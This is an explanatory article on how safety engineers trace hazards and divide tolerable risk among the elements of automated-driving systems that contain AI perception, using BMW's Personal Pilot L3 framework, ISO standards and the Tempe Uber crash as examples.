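# Allocating risk along the chain of effects in a system with an AI element: containment, redundancy and handover

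## What is the chain of effects in a system with an AI element?

Many machines that sense their surroundings, decide on an action and carry it out now contain an AI element, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. One example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in a camera image. Automated cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and software for reading medical scans can all contain AI elements. An AI element affects the world only through the chain of effects, the sequence of elements that runs from a sensor to an actuator (a brake, a motor, a valve). An error in one element passes down the chain until another element stops it or it does harm. Safety engineers therefore have to decide how much risk each element may contribute and where along the chain the AI element's errors must be stopped.

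### From sensor to road

The automated car is the fullest example of the chain. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint publication by eleven carmakers, suppliers and technology firms, lists its elements. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Sensor fusion merges their readings into one set of objects with positions and speeds; sensing and fusion together make up perception. Another element interprets the scene and predicts what each object will do next. Drive planning chooses a path and a speed, motion control converts the plan into steering and braking commands, and the actuators apply them. The vehicle then slows or swerves, and the people in and around it bear the result. Maps, localisation, a driver display and various monitors feed into this main sequence.

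Suppose an automated vehicle's perception places a stationary car half a metre too far to the left. Prediction and planning take that position as input, and the planner computes a path that would be safe if the position were right. Motion control and the brakes then execute the path exactly. The vehicle hits something even though every element after perception has worked correctly.

### The running example

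*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed the safety case for its Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. We use one of the paper's worked examples throughout. The automated car is following another vehicle in a jam when that vehicle steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks theirs. If the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, it hits the stopped car. The scene is short, and a car that blocks only part of the lane is generally harder to detect than one that blocks all of it.

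In the example design, camera, radar and lidar each feed their own neural network, which tracks objects, so the car can still detect an object that one network misses. Werling and colleagues treat these trackers as the main source of uncertainty and assume that the simple logic further down the chain, which checks the safety distance and triggers the brakes, works as specified. They warn that they gave up some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers, and that the production system is somewhat more complicated.

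### Hazard, harm and risk

Failing to brake for the stopped car is a hazard, meaning behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm. A camera tracker that misses the car has made an error, but there is no hazard unless the vehicle as a whole fails to respond. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), makes a slightly finer distinction, separating the hazardous behaviour from the source of harm that it creates. In its model, harm also requires a situation in which the behaviour matters and a failure by the people involved to bring it under control. For example, braking hard for no reason harms nobody on an empty road but may kill someone if a lorry is close behind.

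Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Werling and colleagues express it as injuries per hour of driving, sorted by severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a system can be safe and still injure someone. ISO's definition refers to the moral concepts of society, so deciding which risks are unacceptable is not a technical matter.

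The car can fail to react to an object that is there, such as the stopped car (a false negative), or react to an object that is not there (a false positive). Both can be hazards, and measures against one tend to aggravate the other. A detector that triggers on weaker evidence misses fewer cars but makes the car brake for more shadows. Werling and colleagues therefore write separate top-level requirements, one to avoid the collision and one to avoid needless braking above a comfortable level.

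### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Unwarranted braking can have very different causes, though the occupants would notice no difference. Werling and colleagues list four: a programming error in which the software follows an empty memory reference, a flipped bit in the hardware, a misclassification by a machine-learning component, and the ordinary leftover error of a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements).

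The programming error and the flipped bit are faults, defects in software or hardware that make an element depart from its design. The other two are functional insufficiencies, limits in an element's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. ISO gives the example of a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process the sign properly. A sensor with too short a range is an insufficiency of performance. An insufficiency can stay dormant for years until a specific feature of the situation, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it.

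Zeller's Siemens presentation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, compares two sequences. In the older one, a fault causes an error, the error causes a failure, and the failure leads to a hazard and perhaps an accident. In the newer one, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency together cause hazardous behaviour.

Not everyone finds the division between faults and insufficiencies useful. ISO concedes that one could interpret an insufficiency as a systematic fault, meaning one built in during development, but treats the two separately because the countermeasures differ. Werling and colleagues answer that two frameworks duplicate work and risk leaving a problem covered by neither. They also point out that engineers outside the car industry already count a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety. Their objection about duplicated work is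 fair, but the countermeasures do differ. Engineers can remove a fault once they have found it, whereas they can usually only make a perception error rarer.

### Why an AI element strains the older methods

Methods built for faults compare an element with its specification and correct every deviation. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. A large set of labelled images has to serve as the specification instead, so anything missing from the images is also missing from the specification. Zeller calls this "specification by example". Zeller adds that the inside of a network is hard to divide into functional blocks that a person can understand, as analysts would normally do with a system.

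Engineers also cannot correct every deviation. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error in distance of at most one metre. According to them, current perception systems cannot meet it with "probability 1", because intensive testing will always find violations, and improving the system will reduce their number but never provably to zero. If engineers had to fix every violation before release, they could never release such a system.

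An error can also be hard to detect when no part is broken. In an example from ISO, a car's automatic emergency brake misidentifies a road sign on a motorway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera delivers a good image, the processor runs without error and the brakes respond correctly to the command, so a diagnostic check for broken parts would find none.

Only part of this difficulty comes from machine learning. The Kalman filter in the list above involves no learning, and Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods apply largely regardless of the technology, though problems such as over-fitting, where a network performs well on its training data and worse elsewhere, need extra care. Much of the difficulty arises because no designer can list every situation that may occur on the open road. It is concentrated in learned elements because engineers use them for tasks that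 they cannot fully specify.

### Four standards and the idea of an integrity level

Four standards divide up this ground:

- IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, and industries such as machinery, process plants and nuclear power have their own standards alongside it.
- ISO 26262 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction because of faults.
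- ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise from functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms.
- ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published as a specification ahead of a full standard, adapts and extends the two car standards to AI elements.

The standards also have important gaps. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is itself safe. Werling and colleagues note that if the description of an automated car never mentions potholes, the analysis will produce no requirement about them. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other standards. It also offers principles for building a safety argument rather than detailed requirements, on the grounds that AI applications vary too much and change too fast. ISO currently lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

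Running through several of these standards is the integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must implement and check a safety requirement. IEC 61508, as the automation company Omron explains, separates what a safety function does from how likely it is to do it satisfactorily, and grades the second on a scale of safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities, which Werling and colleagues reproduce:

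| Level | Average probability of failure when a demand occurs | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Car engineers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. They look up the level in a table based on how often the situation arises, how well people could control it and how severe the harm could be, without computing a probability. Aviation has its own scale, the design assurance level (DAL).

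The levels prescribe methods of work because, as Werling and colleagues observe, there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. Developers instead use practices that worked in past projects, with more demanding ones at higher levels. A team building an AI element can therefore follow every practice for ASIL B and still not know how often its network will fail to detect a stopped car. ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve this problem because, on Werling and colleagues' reading, its implementation methods do not vary with the integrity level.

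### Functions on demand, functions in continuous use, and what failure should look like

The table has two columns of numbers because safety functions work in two ways. Some act only on demand. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces text from the IEC, gives anti-lock brakes and the protection systems of chemical plants as examples. Others control the equipment continuously, as fly-by-wire systems do in aircraft, and a dangerous failure in one of these leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. The failure of an on-demand function can lead to harm only if the function is needed while it isn't working.

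IEC 61508 splits the first group again, into "low demand" and "high demand". Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines low demand as up to one demand per year and high demand as anything above that. Werling and colleagues remark that the standard treats high demand much like continuous operation. They instead distinguish discrete events from continuous ones. The half-blocked lane is a discrete event, so they multiply how often it occurs by the probability that the car fails to react. Following a lorry for ten minutes is continuous, so they use a failure rate per hour.

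Designers must also choose what the system does after a failure. Roughly, a fail-safe design goes to a safe state, as when a press stops moving, while a fail-operational design keeps performing the function, perhaps in reduced form. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications on automated driving, and largely the automotive standards too, use these terms without defining them. Their taxonomy treats reduced performance as a separate category, "fail-degraded". In a car, the choice depends on whether someone is ready to take control. Switching off a lane-keeping aid is safe if a driver has both hands on the wheel. If the driver is reading, the system must keep steering and braking until the car stops or a person takes over.

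### Who acts when the system reaches its limits

The levels of driving automation, which ISO adopted from the engineering association SAE, are based largely on this question. They run from 0 to 5, and levels 2 to 4 are relevant here. At all three, the system works only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its engineers designed it.

| Level | Who drives | Who acts at the system's limits |
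|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system steers, accelerates and brakes; the driver watches the road | The driver |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, which also monitors the road | A person who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | The system, which also monitors the road | The system |

At Level 2 the driver must notice the problem without being prompted, and a driver who falls asleep is misusing the system. At Level 3 the person may do another activity but must be able to resume driving within a time that suits that activity. This transfer of control is called the handover. The example system of Werling and colleagues requests a handover when rain begins, before construction sites and when the traffic jam clears. If the driver does not respond in time, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop in its lane. A Level 3 car can therefore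 have its own automatic fallback, so the boundary with Level 4 is less sharp than it looks in the table.

The AI element carries more of the safety burden at Level 3 than at Level 2. In a Level 2 lane-keeping system, a violent steering movement would overwhelm any driver, so engineers cap the steering force with a simple limiter that needs no complex perception and meets the strictest safety level, ASIL D. They rely on the driver to correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so a modest target may be enough for that error, such as one failure in a thousand hours, which road tests can confirm. Werling and colleagues argue that this division of labour no longer works at Level 3. The driver is no longer watching, and capping the actuators does not help when the error is a failure to brake. Every element that detects a stopped car ahead or responds to it must then carry the burden, including the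 neural networks.

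## How do analysts trace a hazard to one element of the chain?

Before engineers can decide how good a camera network has to be, they need to know which of its errors can endanger someone. In the half-blocked lane, the car could fail to brake for the stopped vehicle in many ways, and analysts have several methods for finding them. These methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts at the hazard, at a single element, or at the commands that pass between elements.

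Analysts identify the hazards before tracing them to an element. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) does this for an automated speed control by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the car is meant to do. For braking, "no" or "less" than the situation requires can make the car hit the vehicle ahead, and "more" can make the vehicle behind hit the car.

### Working down from the hazard

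Fault tree analysis begins with a single hazard, which analysts call the top event. They ask what could directly bring it about, ask the same of each answer, and stop when they reach causes that need no further breakdown. Logic gates join the causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur together. Here is a small tree for the running example, assuming that a detection by any one of the three networks is enough to trigger the brakes:

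- The car does not brake in time for the stopped car, because (OR)
  - no detection of the stopped car reaches the braking logic, because (AND)
    - the camera network misses it,
    - the radar network misses it, and
    - the lidar network misses it;
  - a detection arrives, but a software defect keeps the logic from commanding the brakes;
  - the logic commands the brakes, but they do not respond.

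The analyst then identifies the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. This tree has three: the brakes alone, the simple braking logic alone, and the three networks together. One defect in the braking logic can cause a collision, but a miss by the camera network can cause one only if the other two networks also miss the car. The AND gate offers less protection than it seems to if one cause, such as heavy rain, impairs several networks at once.

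An analyst who knows how often each basic cause occurs can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the top event. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, warns that this rarely works for software because reliable error statistics are lacking. The warning applies more to coding defects than to AI elements, because undiscovered bugs can't be counted, but a tester can run a detector on labelled recordings and count how often it misses a car.

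### Working up from an element

A fault tree covers only the hazard at its top. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the elements, their functions and how each function could go wrong, then follows each malfunction up through the system to its effect on the car. The team rates the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance that the planned checks will detect it, then looks for improvements where the ratings are worst.

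The lidar network can miss the stopped car, as in the tree above. It can also misplace the car, as in the earlier half-metre example, so that the lane appears clear. If the design relies on lidar for exact positions, the braking logic will then receive a detection but not brake. The tree has no branch for this failure because it covers only missing detections. A false positive from the same network leads to needless braking, a separate hazard that would need its own tree.

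For software, VDA recommends applying FMEA to functions rather than lines of code, and looking for logic faults such as a wrong change of state or an incomplete interface definition. It also warns that the analysis covers only the states and functions the team already knows about.

### Unsafe commands without a broken element

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find commands that are unsafe in their circumstances, even if every element meets its specification. They name the losses they want to avoid, then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they consider four cases: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it wrongly (too early, too late or too strongly), gives it when it is not needed, or gives it under the wrong conditions. They turn each unsafe case into a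 safety requirement.

Suppose the engineers of the example system chose its following distance on the assumption that the vehicle ahead might slow down but would never suddenly leave the lane. That vehicle then steers away at the last moment, revealing a stopped car. All three networks detect the stopped car in the first frame that shows it, the logic commands full braking at once, and the brakes respond, but the following vehicle still hits it. An analyst who asks how a braking command could come too late has a good chance of finding this case, but a fault tree made up of failed elements would not include it, because no element failed. Analysts can also treat the driver as a controller and ask, for example, what happens if the driver thinks the system is still in charge when it is not.

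According to VDA, STPA takes much longer to document than the classical methods, and teams that want a numerical rating still have to add an FMEA. VDA recommends combining methods, but its flowchart for a safety-related project includes only a system-level FMEA, a fault tree and a software safety analysis for the higher integrity levels, and a check that supposedly independent parts are independent. A team that followed only the flowchart would search thoroughly for faults but could miss both the late command and the perception errors of an AI element.

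### The causal model in ISO 21448

The ISO 21448 model of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies covers perception errors of this kind. In the half-blocked lane, the triggering condition might be a low sun behind the stopped car, and the insufficiency might be too few training images of cars against the sun. The camera network then outputs no object. If nothing further down the chain compensates for the error, the automated car does not brake and can hit the stopped car.

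The surroundings appear twice in this sequence, once as a cause of the error and once as the reason the behaviour is dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate these two roles. The colour of the stopped car can affect the camera image but does not affect whether a failure to brake ends in a collision. Road friction affects the collision, though the camera cannot detect it, and the presence of the stopped car matters in both ways. Analysts can therefore leave out colour and keep friction when they assess how bad a failure to brake would be, but they have to include colour when they test the detector.

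ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify the triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that for a neural network this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss an object because of something in the background, or because of image noise that nobody could describe in words. To prove the cause, a tester would need a second image that differed only in that respect. They propose dividing the expected conditions into classes (by type of vehicle, pose, road layout and weather, for example) and measuring the error rate in each. They concede that engineers who know the cause can fix the problem more easily and make a stronger safety case. Their method also depends more on the test data. If a class contains too few cars seen against a low sun, its measured error rate will be too low.

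### Errors as sequences

The standard's model also gives analysts no way to specify how large an error must be, or how long it must last, before it becomes dangerous. A detector in a moving car examines many images every second and will miss an obstacle in some of them. The car can make up for a single miss by braking slightly harder afterwards, but a long run of misses during the approach can make a collision unavoidable.

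STEAM, Czarnecki and Kuwajima's refinement of the ISO model, treats errors as sequences in time. A hazardous error pattern specifies which sequences are dangerous, for instance "the detector misses the obstacle for more than a certain total time during the approach". A corresponding pattern at vehicle level describes dangerous deviations in the car's behaviour. A run of perception errors may lead to a run of prediction errors and then a run of planning errors. Testers can compare perception output with what was really there, but they have no such reference for prediction, since several futures may be plausible. One example of a prediction error is ruling out a turn that another driver might well make.

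MoSAFE is the accompanying method for finding these patterns. The analyst first works out which interruptions of braking would cause a crash, then reasons backwards through the chain to the detector errors that could produce those interruptions.

### The braking case study

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle and should stop five metres behind it. The braking it needs is *a* = *v*² / 2*d*, where *v* is its current speed and *d* is the distance left to the intended stopping point. The approach begins 112.5 metres from that point, so gentle braking of 1 m/s² is enough. If the braking stops for a while, *d* shrinks while *v* stays high, and the required braking rises. Once it exceeds the brakes' maximum of 8 m/s², the car can no longer stop at the intended point, and if it overshoots by more than five metres, it will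 hit the other vehicle.

The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. In one simulated approach, interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. To avoid examining every possible sequence, the analysis uses the worst single interruption as a bound on all the others. This relies on a theorem that the paper states but does not prove. The bound gives the following limits for total lost braking time, with severity running from S0 (the mildest class) to S3 (the most serious):

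| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

Analysts next look for the errors that could reduce the car's braking time by this much. Two ordinary software components, a tracker and a planner, lie between the detector and the braking command. In the simplified model, the planner stops braking whenever it receives no obstacle. The tracker keeps an object on its list for a few frames after the detector loses it, so it can compensate for some misses but never adds any. An approach lasts up to 15 seconds at ten frames per second, which gives at most 150 frames. A collision from this cause is impossible if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of them. The requirement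 on the AI element therefore limits how often it may miss the vehicle in 19 or more frames of one approach. How strict that limit should be depends on the risk budget.

The backward reasoning ends at the detector, because nobody can calculate which images would make a neural network miss a car. Testers instead have to estimate from recordings how often it misses one. If that rate is too high, engineers can improve the network, make the later elements more tolerant of its errors, or exclude the conditions in which it performs badly.

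Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on WISE-ADS, a complete driving system running in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to that system, which can stop within 56 frames in the scenario, and the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They then deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment, running 100 simulations for each number. Deleting 23 detections caused no collisions, deleting 24 caused collisions in 17% of the simulations, and deleting 27 always caused a collision. The model had underestimated how many missed frames were safe, mainly because it assumed that a car that loses sight of the obstacle accelerates as hard as it can.

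The result supports the method, but it comes from one scenario in a simulator. The paper's safety argument uses the simulated threshold of 24 misses in 56 frames, although the model guarantees safety only up to 16. The higher figure has weaker support because 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The backward reasoning also requires interfaces that people can interpret, such as a list of objects with distances. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that their method does not apply to systems that consist mainly of neural networks, because the parts exchange internal numbers with no clear meaning.

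### Errors of degree

An ordinary fault tree treats each event as either happening or not, but many perception errors are a matter of degree. In the same case study, a car that always brakes 14% too weakly overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating as it gets closer. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than two metres and stays within its five-metre margin. An event called "insufficient braking" would group these harmless cases with fatal ones.

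Czarnecki and Kuwajima keep the tree but define each event as crossing a threshold, such as "19 or more misses in 150 frames". These thresholds depend on one another. If the speed sensor reads about 7% too low, the car calculates about 14% too little braking, which leaves less time to make up for missed frames, so the analyst has to recalculate the limit on misses for the worst speed error that still counts as normal. Then, if the two kinds of error are rare and independent, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the probability of too many misses plus the probability of an abnormal speed reading.

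### Passing the analysis along the supply chain

A carmaker often buys a sensor or a detector from a supplier that has analysed the part without knowing the whole car. VDA's non-binding recommendation is that the carmaker first agree with the supplier on the format, the method and a list of "assumptions of use". The carmaker then checks the supplier's analysis for completeness and consistency, and compares its assumptions with the conditions in the vehicle. Any discrepancy counts as a new or modified risk. The carmaker adds it to the overall analysis, sends the supplier new requirements, and verifies the combined result.

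VDA gives the example of a sensor that gives stable results up to 85°C, but which the carmaker installs where it can reach 100°C. In another example, a supplier has analysed what happens if its control unit fails to transmit data, but the customer still has to analyse what happens if that unit receives wrong data from another company's unit.

The relevant assumptions for an AI element are harder to write down than a temperature. A supplier may have measured its detector's error rate with a camera at one height, behind one type of windscreen and on one country's roads, and that rate may not hold under other conditions. A limit on error patterns at the interface, like those Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive, would help because the supplier could test the detector against it without the rest of the car. The carmaker would still have to check that the supplier's test conditions match its own. VDA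 notes that the parties may use different methods and levels of detail, and that suppliers may regard parts of an analysis as confidential.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was in control, a human operator sat in the driver's seat, and street lights lit the dry road.

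The sensors worked, and the failure began with classification. The system combined radar, lidar and camera data, as KPBS (2019) reported, and first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then changed its classification of her several times and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings, failed to predict that her path would cross the vehicle's lane.

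The changing labels led to the failed prediction because of a design choice. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter summary of the investigation, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it relabelled the object. Without a history of her positions, it could not determine that she was moving into the vehicle's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around an obstacle it treated as stationary. A moment later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

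When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The formula from the braking study shows how much harder the car had to brake because of the delay. *Blind Spot* reports a speed of roughly 40 miles per hour (18 m/s) at this moment. To stop within 1.2 seconds' travel at that speed, a car must immediately brake at about 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit of its brakes. With 5.6 seconds remaining, about 1.6 m/s² would have been enough, which is typical of an ordinary approach to a red light.

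Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these were known to act erratically, so the vehicle only began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking was also off while Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible at the time. The operator was the last safeguard, but Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one.

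The unstable classifier was part of the problem, and a stable one might well have prevented the crash. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. But the changing labels were dangerous only because the tracker discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. Analysts could have found this flaw by using an FMEA to examine the effects of a label change, without any improvement to the network. In a fault tree, the driving system's late response would sit under an AND gate with the absence of automatic emergency braking and the operator's failure to intervene. An STPA would also cover the lack of a useful warning to the operator.

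If analysts stopped at the classifier, they would leave all of these in place for the next classifier and miss the decisions behind them. Streetsblog USA reported from the investigation that the Uber team had no formal safety plan, dedicated safety staff or proper operating procedures. One NTSB recommendation, quoted in the federal road safety regulator's reply (NHTSA, 2020), was to impose a new requirement on organisations that test developmental automated driving systems.

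### Why the list of hazards is never complete

According to Smart Cities Dive's summary, the NTSB also found that the vehicle was not programmed to react to jaywalkers. Herzberg crossed about 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest crosswalk, at a place that pedestrians had used before. The designers had not considered this case, and the methods above offer limited protection against such omissions. Fault trees and FMEAs include only the causes and malfunctions that analysts thought to list. The questions in STPA are more open, but an analyst whose model of the road has people crossing only at crosswalks will not apply them to people crossing elsewhere.

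VDA states that a team cannot identify every risk and must cover the most critical ones. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reserve part of the permitted crash rate for dangerous situations missing from their list, and suggest estimating the size of that part from established catalogues of traffic scenarios. This is better than assuming that part is zero, but the catalogues contain only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined, so the estimate is least reliable for the rare and strange cases it is supposed to cover.

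## How is the tolerable risk divided among the elements?

Once engineers know which errors of an element can lead to a hazard, they have to decide how often each error may occur. They start with a tolerable rate of injuries for the whole vehicle, give part of it to each hazardous scenario, and divide that part into risk budgets for the elements that have to work in the scenario.

### From accident statistics to a total

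The BMW framework behind the running example follows this route. BMW published it in March 2025 with co-authors from Exida, Eracons and the Technical University of Munich. Werling and colleagues derive the total from a "positive risk balance", meaning that switching the system on must on average reduce the risk compared with human driving. They count only crashes the automated car causes. The condition applies separately to each level of severity, so fewer light injuries cannot make up for additional deaths. A safety factor then lowers the permitted rate further below the human rate.

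For their example, they assume that human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable traffic. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour and 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They call such numbers illustrative, so the figures below are not BMW's real targets.

The total tolerable risk depends heavily on what engineers compare the system with. If they restrict the system to roads where people seldom crash, the rate for human drivers is lower, and so is the tolerable risk. The principle of minimum endogenous mortality instead starts from the natural death rate in the age group where it is lowest. Werling and colleagues take that rate as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, allow a new technology to add a twentieth of it, and assume 400 hours of driving a year. This gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, two and a half times the rate for human drivers in their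 traffic example.

### Dividing the total among scenarios

For a short event such as the half-blocked lane, the framework links the budget to the car's behaviour with one formula:

*injury rate = scenario rate × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury*

For a continuous task, the share of driving time spent on the task and the failure rate per hour replace the first two factors.

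Engineers first apply the formula to a car that never reacts. Werling and colleagues do this for a tree that falls between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving, that a collision is then certain, and that the probability of severe injury is 0.1. The result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, about 0.4% of the human rate, so they accept the risk and write no requirement for falling trees.

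If the risk is too high, engineers can change the product. In one example, the planned sensors could not realistically meet the permitted failure rate calculated for automatic lane changes, so the team drops the function. Engineers write a safety requirement and reserve a risk budget for it only if such changes don't work. The budget is provisional, because later measurements may show that one scenario needs a larger share and another needs less.

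ISO 26262 has no shared total of this kind. Its lookup table applies the same built-in threshold to every hazard, however many there are. A car with fifty hazards could therefore meet the threshold for each and still injure more people than a car with five. Werling and colleagues see this as a reason to give each scenario its own budget.

### The partially blocked lane

Werling and colleagues assume that the car meets a half-blocked lane once every 50 hours of operation, or 0.02 times per hour. They define the scenario so that a car that does not react always crashes, which makes the probability of collision 1. They put the probability that someone dies in the collision at 0.1. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours.

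They allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the assumed human rate for all fatal crashes. Solving the formula for the car's behaviour gives

*probability of failing to react* = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may therefore fail in at most one of every two million encounters. The ISO 26262 table assigns the same hazard ASIL B. Because the probability cannot be converted directly into an ASIL, as Werling and colleagues point out, engineers have two targets for one requirement.

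The other factors in the formula are estimates too. If cars stop between lanes every 25 hours instead of every 50, the permitted probability halves. The multiplication can also understate the risk when one condition affects several factors. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, where the car fails to react with probability 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a collision is fatal with probability 0.02. In the other half, at high speed, these probabilities are 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.18. The averages are still 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, so the formula gives 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, but the true rate is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates in such cases, or dividing the scenario into narrower ones. For the most dangerous scenarios, they replace the formula with a simulation that varies speed, detection distance and the other conditions together.

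### Why nobody can test the target directly

The obvious way to check the target would be to expose the finished car to the scenario many times. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability from such trials as

*estimated probability = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)*

The estimated probability of failure starts at one half and falls as the car passes more trials. It reaches 5 × 10⁻⁷ after about two million trials without a failure, or about four million with one failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, two million encounters would take 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. Engineers could stage the scene on a test track, but Werling and colleagues rule out two million repetitions because of the time and cost.

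Even two million trials would be a fairly lenient test. A car whose true failure probability lay exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of completing them without a failure, and a slightly worse car would have almost the same chance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a stricter procedure based on ISO 21448. The tester decides in advance how large a chance of passing an unacceptable system is tolerable, and the length of a failure-free test follows from it:

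*test length* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

Here *α* is the chance of wrongly passing the system and *A* is the highest acceptable failure rate. With *α* at 5%, testing the half-blocked lane would take about six million encounters. A single failure ends the test, and the tester may not simply extend it, because repeated extensions would give an unsafe system more chances to pass.

A draft ISO specification for automated driving, quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. If engineers calculated the amount for Level 3 with the same statistics as for Level 2, they would need more road testing than is feasible. Engineers therefore have to combine road tests of the finished car with evidence about its parts.

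### Elements in series

In the half-blocked lane, perception, the braking logic and the brakes are in series, which means that the whole function fails if any one of them fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that the chain fails is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

For small probabilities, this is almost the same as *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃. For example, if each of the three elements fails once in 100 demands, the exact result is 2.97% and the sum is 3%.

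The sum is also a safe upper limit when failures are not independent. If two elements sometimes fail in the same encounter, adding their probabilities counts that encounter twice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, use this property when they add up the risks from perception, planning and actuators. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.)

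Here is one possible division of the budget for the half-blocked lane, with invented shares:

| Element | Permitted probability of failure per encounter |
|---|---|
| Perception | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Braking logic | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brakes | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole chain | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each element has to be more reliable than the chain as a whole. Testing perception alone would take 2.5 million failure-free trials, half a million more than testing the complete car. Better brakes would hardly help, since even perfect ones would free only 12% of the budget. Dividing the budget therefore gives each team a target, but it doesn't make the required reliability easier to demonstrate. To make that easier, Werling and colleagues share the detection task among three sensor channels, each of which is allowed to fail far more often than the three together.

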